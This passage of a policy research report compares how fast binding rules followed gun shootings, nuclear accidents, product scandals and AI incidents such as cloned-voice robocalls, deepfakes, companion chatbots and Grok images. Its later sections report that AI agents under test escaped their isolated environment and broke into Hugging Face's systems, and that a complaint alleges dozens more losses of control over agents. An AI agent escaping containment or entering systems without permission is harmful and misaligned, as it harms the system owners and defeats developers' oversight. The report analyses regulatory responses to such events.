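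They used a method called difference-in-differences. For each state with a shooting, they measured how the number of gun bills and laws changed in the following year, then subtracted the change over the same period in states without a shooting. This works only if the timing of shootings is close to random, so they checked whether 32 economic, demographic and policy variables predicted shootings. Only unemployment did, and higher unemployment went with fewer gun bills, so it could not have produced their result. When they assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, the effect disappeared.

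A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in that state the next year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death in the shooting increased the number of bills by about 2.3%. An extra hour of gun coverage on the national evening news in the ten days after a shooting went with 13% more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the two effects are hard to separate. Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of gun deaths in the period. By a very imprecise estimate, one death in a mass shooting led to as many new bills as around 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Lawmakers reacted much more to the event than to the size of the problem, as the tragedy narrative predicts.

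The effect on laws was much weaker. The number of gun laws rose by about 9% across all states, an estimate too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. Whether the laws tightened or loosened gun restrictions depended on who ran the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
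| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | +115% | a fall, not significant |

Shootings had no clear effect on laws that tightened restrictions under either party, except that both parties passed more such laws after shootings that killed ten or more people. That exception is based on only 11 combinations of state and year.

The results on direction need some caution. Luca and colleagues paid pairs of readers to label each law as tightening or loosening, but the pairs often disagreed, so this part of the analysis uses only 37% of the laws. The design also can't detect a federal response, since that would affect every state at once. The data end in 2014, and Christopher Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that better-organised campaigners for gun control would probably be readier with specific proposals after later shootings.

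Still, this is the best evidence here on what happens after incidents that nobody selected for their outcomes. Attention rose reliably and led to proposals, but laws passed mainly where the governing party already had something it wanted to enact. After a 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the state's legislature voted to let teachers carry guns in school. In such a case, a forecaster might correctly predict a law within a year but expect it to do the opposite of what it does.

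Gun policy is unusually partisan, and product safety has often been less so. The House passed its toy safety bill 407 to 0, for example. The findings on laws may therefore not apply well to products, but the finding that bills are much easier to get than laws probably still applies.

### Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Binding international agreements are harder to reach than national laws. The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI geopolitics, examined nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and pandemics to see when a crisis leads to an international agreement. It proposes that five conditions need to be in place before or during the crisis: an established institution that can convene governments, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests, and a ready solution.

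| Accident | Harm | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, March 1979 | Too small to measure | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, April 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months; a disputed estimate of 9,000 later cancer deaths | Two binding treaties within five months |
| Fukushima, Japan, March 2011 | An estimated 130 later cancer deaths | A non-binding action plan |

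Fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation, and it withheld the full extent of the damage until August. This made it obvious that no treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency had technical experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Two treaties followed, one requiring early notification of accidents and the other covering assistance.

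Three Mile Island exposed failures in American regulation, which the United States could fix by itself. It also frightened people enough that about 140,000 left the area. The accident led to reforms of the nuclear regulator, and the industry set up its own inspection body within the year. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world copied that model.

Fukushima received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents as Chernobyl, but it led to no comparable treaty. The Option Space attributes the difference to Chernobyl's combination of cross-border harm, a prepared institution and favourable politics. A simpler reason may also be that the notification and assistance treaties already existed by 2011, which left less for a new treaty to do. National governments still reacted strongly. AI Impacts records that Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and that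 Germany decided to close its own for good. It therefore seems wrong to score Fukushima as a failure by counting only treaties.

In the ozone case, a ready remedy and a cooperative industry helped produce a fast rule. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerants and sprays could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers fought regulation for about a decade. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol only two years later. By then the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and had reason to want a worldwide phase-out.

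COVID-19 is hard to explain with the five conditions. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm was worldwide, but countries still took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which the United States did not join. The Option Space attributes this partly to the dispute over where the virus came from and partly to governments putting their own voters first.

### Why the pattern is weak evidence

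The table has only 25 incidents, but seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways. The features also tend to occur together. The elixir case had a pending bill, a clear cause, a single maker, child victims and a cluster of deaths, so it can't show which of these Congress responded to. All six incidents with child victims also had an undisputed cause, so the table can't show how Congress or an agency would treat a disputed injury to children. Dinitrophenol is useful because it had some of these features without others, but it is one case, and the law didn't class it as a drug.

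The larger difficulty is that people wrote the explanations after the outcomes were known. Birkland calls the theory of focusing events "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it can identify a focusing event only from its effects. "Favourable political mood" has the same problem, since it is easy to find once a law has passed but hard to measure beforehand. The Option Space also describes its five conditions as a rough map with messy overlaps.

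Two medical scandals from the AI Impacts list show how little a checklist of incident features might have helped forecasters at the time. In 1964 it emerged that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings, the case led to lawsuits, and more hospitals set up review committees, but the list records no new statute. In 1972 newspapers revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. Both scandals had vulnerable victims, an undisputed cause and an institution to blame. The Tuskegee study was worse and had lasted far longer, and its exposure came a year after a similar scandal over children deliberately infected with hepatitis. Those differences seem decisive now, but a forecaster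 in 1972 would have had the 1964 case as a precedent for no new statute.

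## How quickly have binding AI rules followed AI incidents so far?

Four AI incidents have led to binding rules, which were enacted between 17 days and about 18 months later. By early December 2026, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had led to bills, lawsuits and voluntary pledges, but no federal rule.

| Incident | Count starts | Binding rule | Old power or new statute | Enactment lag | Compliance lag |
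|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall in a cloned voice | 22 January 2024 | Federal Communications Commission ruling, 8 February 2024 | Statute of 1991 | 17 days | 17 days |
| Sexual deepfakes | Early November 2023 | Take It Down Act, 19 May 2025 | New federal statute | 18 months | 30 months |
| Teenagers' deaths linked to companion chatbots | 23 October 2024 | New York companion law, 9 May 2025 | New state statute | 6 months | 12 months |
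| | | California's SB 243, 13 October 2025 | New state statute | 12 months | 14 months |
| Grok "undressing" images | Start of January 2026 | EU ban, in force 27 July 2026 | Amendment to a 2024 statute | 7 months | 11 months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 21 July 2026 | No federal rule so far | | more than 4 months | |

Each lag starts with national publicity of the incident, as in the historical cases. Unlike the historical table, this one includes state law, because states imposed the duties on chatbot companies.

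### The robocall of January 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. News outlets reported the calls on 22 January. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which forbids most calls using an artificial or recorded voice unless the person called has agreed to them. The ruling took effect immediately.

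The Agriculture Department had also relied on an existing law in 1994, when it decided that ground beef containing a dangerous strain of E. coli was already "adulterated" under the old meat law. The FCC also had a head start, having opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, and few people wanted to defend fake calls from the president.

But the ruling covers only phone calls, not online video, and callers who have consent may still use cloned voices. That September, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million for breaking an older rule against falsifying caller ID.

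The ruling may also carry less weight than it did in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could decide that a cloned voice isn't "artificial", although the plain meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. A group of 14-year-olds in Aledo, Texas, had a similar experience the same month. The New Jersey case became national news in early November. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, and tens of millions of people saw one post before the company removed it.

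Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it in December, but the House didn't vote before that Congress ended, so the bill lapsed and the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The enactment lag is 18 months from the New Jersey story, or 16 from the Swift images.

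The Act counts here because it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which began on 19 May 2026 after companies had a year to prepare. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images, real or fake, without the person's consent, but that part alone wouldn't count, just as the 1983 law against tampering with medicines didn't.

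Civil-liberties groups objected that the 48-hour limit would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking it, and that people could abuse the complaint system. These objections were reasonable but changed few votes. The House had passed its 2007 toy safety bill by nearly the same margin, also after a scandal involving children.

### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. Few people outside his family knew of the connection until his mother sued the company that October, so the lag count starts then, eight months after his death.

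New York acted first, when its legislature put a section on AI companions into the state budget that the governor signed on 9 May 2025. Since 5 November 2025, companies have had to keep a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. Budgets have to pass, so a provision inside one doesn't need to pass on its own. The drug safety powers that followed Vioxx became law in a similar way.

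California's SB 243 had been before the legislature since January 2025. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, discussed the case with the company's chief executive and was "encouraged", according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October as part of a wider package (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, 2025). He signed it 48 days after the Raine lawsuit, but most of the legislative work came before that lawsuit, so the 12 months from the Setzer lawsuit are the fairer measure.

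Newsom vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, which the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy group, describes as having more substantial limits on chatbots. EPIC gives 1 July 2027 as the effective date of SB 243, but that is when companies must begin sending the state annual reports. The main duties, such as the procedure for suicidal users, began on 1 January 2026.

In the historical cases, rules came slowly when the cause of the harm was disputed. Here, too, the companies deny that their chatbots were responsible for the deaths. The states may have moved quickly anyway because their rules require so little. A company can add a reminder and a crisis hotline without conceding anything about its product's effects on teenagers, whereas the FDA had to decide whether pelvic mesh did more harm than good before restricting it.

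Congress has been slower. In September 2026, almost 23 months after the Setzer lawsuit, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups sent Senate leaders a letter that still listed child safety rules for chatbots among the issues deserving attention (ARI, 2026). Florida instead used existing law to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of deceiving the public about the dangers of ChatGPT, including its dangers to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

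### Grok and the European ban

Around the end of 2025, users of X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed. By the first days of January 2026, news outlets around the world were reporting this.

Regulators with existing powers acted first. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around 10 January and lifted the blocks within weeks. The British communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations that month under their online platform laws. The blocks were binding, unlike the investigations, so the lag is about ten days if measured by the fastest binding government response.

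The EU then amended the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban came into force on 27 July 2026 and has applied since 2 December. Seven months was very quick compared with the seven years the EU took to replace its medical device rules after the PIP breast implant scandal.

The ban probably came quickly in large part because legislators added it to a bill that was already under way. In November 2025, before the Grok scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment meant to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the amendment had to be in force before then to postpone them. It took effect six days before that date. The Grok images seem to have prompted the ban, but a separate bill would almost certainly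 have taken longer.

### The legislative record after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July, and the lag is counted from that day. The table lists the main government responses up to early December.

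| Date in 2026 | Response | Does it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | No, a bill |
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act introduced in the House | No, a bill |
| 9 September | California signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 binds auditors |
| Mid-September | California's governor orders agencies to develop AI safety plans | No, it binds state agencies |
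| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | No, voluntary |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee hearing | No |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Only if a court orders changes, and then only OpenAI |
| 3 December | White House publishes deadlines for the accord | No, voluntary |
| Early December | Two new frontier AI bills join a third, revised one in Congress | No, bills |

The first bill came two days after the incident. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes this bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model. After consulting the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown of any system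 judged capable of "catastrophic harm". Companies would also have to report incidents and keep the evidence.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would do much less. Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, want to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year after enactment to write standards for deploying AI agents safely, including tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Most AI companies would therefore have no new duty even if Congress passed it unchanged. Several security firms and trade groups support the bill.

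So far, AI incidents seem to have followed the pattern of American mass shootings, which reliably led to more gun bills but had a much weaker effect on gun laws. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (September 2026) reported that Congress had done little about a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards.

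The most serious attempt was in the Senate, where Cruz and Klobuchar, the pair behind the Take It Down Act, were negotiating with the majority leader, John Thune. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft also included a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws.

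The break-in may not have prompted these talks. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to the negotiations, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Coxon had warned that the race between AI companies might end in human extinction. A resignation isn't an incident in the sense used here, because no product caused harm or nearly did. If a law resulted from these talks, a researcher would have to choose between 21 July and early September as the start of the lag, and might reasonably doubt that either event caused the law.

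By 29 September the talks had stalled, and the senators expected no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz still wanted to move forward, but said a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, as the first version of the Take It Down Act did.

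Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September, chaired the hearing on 30 September. He asked why the law shouldn't simply make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a split over China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not stop if the United States paused, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about losing ground. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that censors its internet so heavily would let rogue agents operate freely on it.

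*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that had been proposed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it before the end of December, their compliance lag would be almost two years.

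### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day the Senate's impasse became public, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a safety agreement. It includes independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, but it is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The accord had no dates at first, but SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting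 on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Voluntary agreements can have real effects, as the magnet sellers' agreements of 2012 did. But an agency was already pursuing those sellers under existing law, and it could check whether shops still sold the magnet sets. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether an AI company's internal standards are any good.

It is less clear how voluntary the government's checks on new models are in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But according to The Washington Times (2026), the executive order Trump signed in June, seven weeks before the break-in, sets a voluntary window for companies to give the government early access and explicitly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. The White House showed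 a later framework to a few companies in August but didn't publish it, and LaCasse reports that one campaign group has sued to obtain the text. If companies now wait for official approval before releasing a model, no published rule requires it, so the practice can't count as a binding rule here.

### What binds AI companies in December 2026

No new federal rule has followed the break-in, and neither of California's two new statutes imposes binding rules on AI developers. A press release from the California State Senate describes SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a voluntary framework. A state agency will approve independent organisations that assess AI models, and developers can choose whether to use them. AB 1405 is binding on auditors. The state must set up a register of auditors by January 2029, and unregistered firms will then be barred from selling the audits the law covers.

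Newsom signed both bills 50 days after OpenAI's announcement, but that interval overstates the speed of the response because legislators had introduced them in early 2025. LaCasse points out that neither requires a kill switch. Newsom vetoed a bill with that requirement in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that after the summer's incidents he brought back parts of the vetoed bill by ordering state agencies to develop safety plans. Those plans may eventually become rules for companies.

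Breaking into someone else's computers was already illegal. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection law might also apply. Criminal statutes, he added, traditionally depend on proving human intent, which makes them hard to apply when software did the breaking in. Ohm would prefer a clear new law to years of confusing court cases.

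The lead-painted toys of 2007 were already illegal too, and Congress still passed a new law.

California's case also relies on existing law. Bonta announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the company's announcement. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint uses the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

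The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, after disclosing 27 publicly. If that is right, counting only publicized incidents would miss most of them. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were also pressing the company for answers.

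### Rules that came without a disaster

Some of the most important AI rules didn't follow an incident, so they have no enactment lag. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU published the final law in July 2024, 39 months later. ChatGPT's popularity led legislators to add duties for makers of general-purpose models, and those duties began to apply in August 2025.

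After the same 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. He signed a new California bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after rejecting the old one. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it sets up a way for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, protects whistleblowers and creates a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce. Since January 2026, the largest developers have also had to publish their safety frameworks.

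New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its duties start in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A forecaster who counts only rules that followed disasters will miss all of these rules. Because of them, some binding duties were already in place when the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, although it is doubtful that those duties fit the incident well. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death or injury. The EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, but OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. Bonta is responsible for enforcing SB 53, but his complaint does not use it, as far as Xinhua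 and Boone report.

### Rules that governments have delayed or tried to override

The EU amendment that banned nudification apps within a year of a scandal also postponed the high-risk duties, which cover uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. *The National Law Review*'s July 2026 article on the amendment gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the first group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the second. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. The closest precedent is the L-tryptophan case, where the supplement law that followed the deaths also loosened the rules.

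The main push in the United States has been to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn supporters tried to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter opposing it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Congress left the provision out. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

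The FCC had acted on the robocall in 17 days. Under a new chairman, it too considered overriding state AI laws, and in September 2025 it asked for comments on whether it could use its own powers to do so. More than 20 attorneys general objected, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

Since the break-in, the pressure to override state laws has weakened but not disappeared. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift. But the Cruz and Klobuchar draft contained an override in September, and the campaigners' letter that month urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Sabin reports that at the start of September, American officials were still telling the G20 group of large economies to take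 a hands-off approach to AI.

### How the AI lags compare with the historical ones

The AI lags look short. Their Kaplan-Meier median is about seven months, compared with 31 months for the 25 historical incidents under the same method. The AI figure counts each incident once, with its first binding rule, and treats the break-in as censored.

Much of that gap disappears when both lists use the same inclusion criteria. The historical table contains no state laws. Leaving them out of the AI list as well makes the chatbot deaths another censored case, with no federal rule by mid-September 2026, and raises the AI median from seven months to 18, close to the 20 months for the historical statutes. With only five AI incidents, one of them can move the median by almost a year, so neither AI median deserves much confidence.

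The AI cases are also recent. The earliest of the five became national news in November 2023, so none of their lags could yet exceed 37 months. The lag was longer than that for six of the 20 historical incidents that led to a rule. The table may therefore be missing slower AI rules that are still to come.

The short AI lags had familiar causes. The FCC had an old statute and an easy remedy, as the FDA did after the Tylenol poisonings. The EU and New York each used a bill that was going to pass anyway. The only case that required a new act of Congress took 18 months, although almost nobody voted against it. That case is a better guide to what Congress might do about Hugging Face than the FCC's ruling, which took 17 days.

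All four completed cases are on the list because a rule followed, the same selection bias that affects the famous drug disasters. AI incidents with a longer wait are easy to find. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing there within days. The federal road-safety agency first issued a general order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving on 29 June 2021, 39 months after Herzberg's death.

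## How far do the historical rates carry over to AI?

The historical rates are a reasonable starting point for AI harms with identifiable victims, such as the fake nude pictures that students have made of girls in their class. They are a much weaker guide to AI systems escaping their developers' control or criminals using AI to attack thousands of people at once, because few past cases resemble these.

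People who object to comparing AI with drugs or toys often cite obstacles that also delayed regulation of older industries. Patent-medicine makers lobbied hard, ephedra injuries were difficult to trace, and the FDA repeatedly lacked the power it needed. The base rate already includes these delays, so counting them again would make the predicted lag too long. An obstacle should change the estimate only if it is much greater for AI than in the old cases, or if it is a reason to base the estimate on some of those cases and ignore others.

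### No agency can block a model

The nearest thing to a federal AI regulator is a testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump's June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats even this as a sharp change of course, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that officials still have no authority to approve or block a launch. Staff at the centre have also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

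This rules out the quickest kind of rule in the historical table. The FDA could bind drug makers 37 days after the Tylenol poisonings because Congress had given it the authority twenty years earlier. An AI incident will get a response that fast only if an existing law covers it, as the 1991 telephone law covered the cloned-voice robocalls. Otherwise Congress has to act, and the better starting point is the 20-month median for statutes, or something longer, since that median leaves out the incidents Congress ignored.

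The lack of an AI agency lengthens the estimate less than it may seem to. Some of the slowest cases, such as the Sudafed poisonings and table saws, fell to agencies that already had the power to act. When Congress acted at all, it usually did so within about two years. The larger delay comes after Congress acts, when a new regulator has to hire experts and write its rules. The FDA was already a large agency, and it still took almost five and a half years to finish the main rules under the 2011 food safety law.

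### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

A rule would probably take even longer if Congress tried to copy the FDA's drug approval system. The idea has had prominent supporters. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then played down the remark.

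Daniel Carpenter, the FDA historian cited earlier on the elixir disaster, argues in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that approval regulation works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, may not meet. He defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it at all.

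| What approval depends on | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can define | One molecule | Unclear when an altered model becomes a new product |
| A company that is responsible for it | The firm that files the application | Developers are mostly known, but many others can alter or deploy their models |
| A known list of possible harms | Mostly known, after a century of research | Some harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
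| Development that the regulator can see | Hard to hide | Depends on detecting training runs |
| Few enough companies to watch | Manageable, especially within one disease | Few now, but cheaper methods could add many |

The definition of the product matters because drug testing relies on pooling results from thousands of patients who all took the same molecule. But a small team can cheaply alter a finished AI model through low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If every altered model needs approval, the regulator will have too many to examine properly, but if few do, dangerous ones will escape review.

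Carpenter doesn't rule out approval. He suggests that regulators could test AI models the way they stress-test banks, by looking for the conditions under which the models fail, although he knows of no financial regulator that requires such a test before a product's release. He also suggests that governments could try out parts of the system and drop those that don't work.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, reaches a similar view from a position more sympathetic to regulation. The institute thinks the FDA's methods best fit specific uses of AI, because a tool with a defined purpose either does its job or doesn't. For the general models underneath, it suggests borrowing from financial rules on systemic risk. The FDA already reviews some of the narrower products. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues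 that governments should seriously consider approval for frontier models, notes that the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

AI Now also stresses that the FDA's power comes mainly from controlling entry to the market and weakens once a product is on sale. A check before sale would have come too late to stop the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that outside auditors examine how a company uses its models internally as well as the products it sells.

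*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes any such system, arguing that slow approval also kills people. Its main example is the beta blocker propranolol. The FDA first approved the drug in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers killed thousands of people a year. Officials take the blame when an approved drug harms somebody, but few people notice the patients who died waiting, so the agency has a reason to be too cautious. By this argument, delaying an AI model could hold up medical diagnosis, cyber defence and much else at once.

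That incentive is real, but the essay leaves out the benefits of the same caution, which kept thalidomide off the American market while the drug injured thousands of babies elsewhere. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. But those years run from discovery to registration, and companies spend most of them on their own research and trials. Comparing the length of a review with the life of a model is fairer. A 30-day review would take up 7% to 10% of a 10-to-15-month life, and a six-month review 40% to 60%.

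The essay raises a legal objection that toolmakers and meatpackers never had. Because AI models produce text, a court might treat a licensing requirement as a restriction on speech before publication, which the First Amendment rarely allows. A lawsuit could then get the rule suspended or struck down after the government published it, as happened with the first magnet rule.

Congress acted quickly on drug approval in 1938 and 1962, but each time it already had a bill and an agency to run the system. A general approval system for AI would start without an experienced regulator or an agreed definition of the product, so it would probably take much longer than a narrow rule, such as a requirement to remove fake nude images within 48 hours.

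### Harm that is hard to trace, and a product with many uses

AI Now lists proof of causation among the main barriers to holding AI companies liable. When a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If a company rejects job applicants using software built on another firm's model, either firm can blame the other.

Disputes over harm were common in the historical cases, and rules usually came more slowly where they arose. A forecast for a disputed AI harm should therefore start from slower cases such as pelvic mesh and Vioxx, without adding more time for the dispute, because their lags already include that delay.

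AI also leaves evidence that drugs don't. A developer can log every conversation and every command an agent runs, so investigators may be able to reconstruct exactly what happened. But the developer holds the logs, and it may be as slow to share them as Metabolife was to share the complaints it received about ephedra.

No single fix covers a product that writes school essays, software and malicious code. Medical devices had a similar problem, which helped to delay the law on them. So far, governments have avoided this by regulating one use of AI at a time, such as cloned voices on the telephone or companion chatbots. Narrow rules can come quickly, but they put few duties on the underlying general models. The variety of AI's uses therefore mainly delays rules on the models themselves.

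### China and the lobbyists

Rivalry with China has no close parallel among the historical cases. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The nearest precedent, a weak one, is the remark about foreign competitors that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's acting chairman made when the agency dropped its table saw rule and several others.

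Rivalry with China is a reason to expect AI rules to come more slowly than the historical rates suggest, but mostly those that would hold back the most capable models. It didn't stop Congress from passing the Take It Down Act. Since August 2023, China itself has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government. Those rules are largely about political content and wouldn't prevent a loss of control over AI, but they weaken the argument that any regulation would give China the lead.

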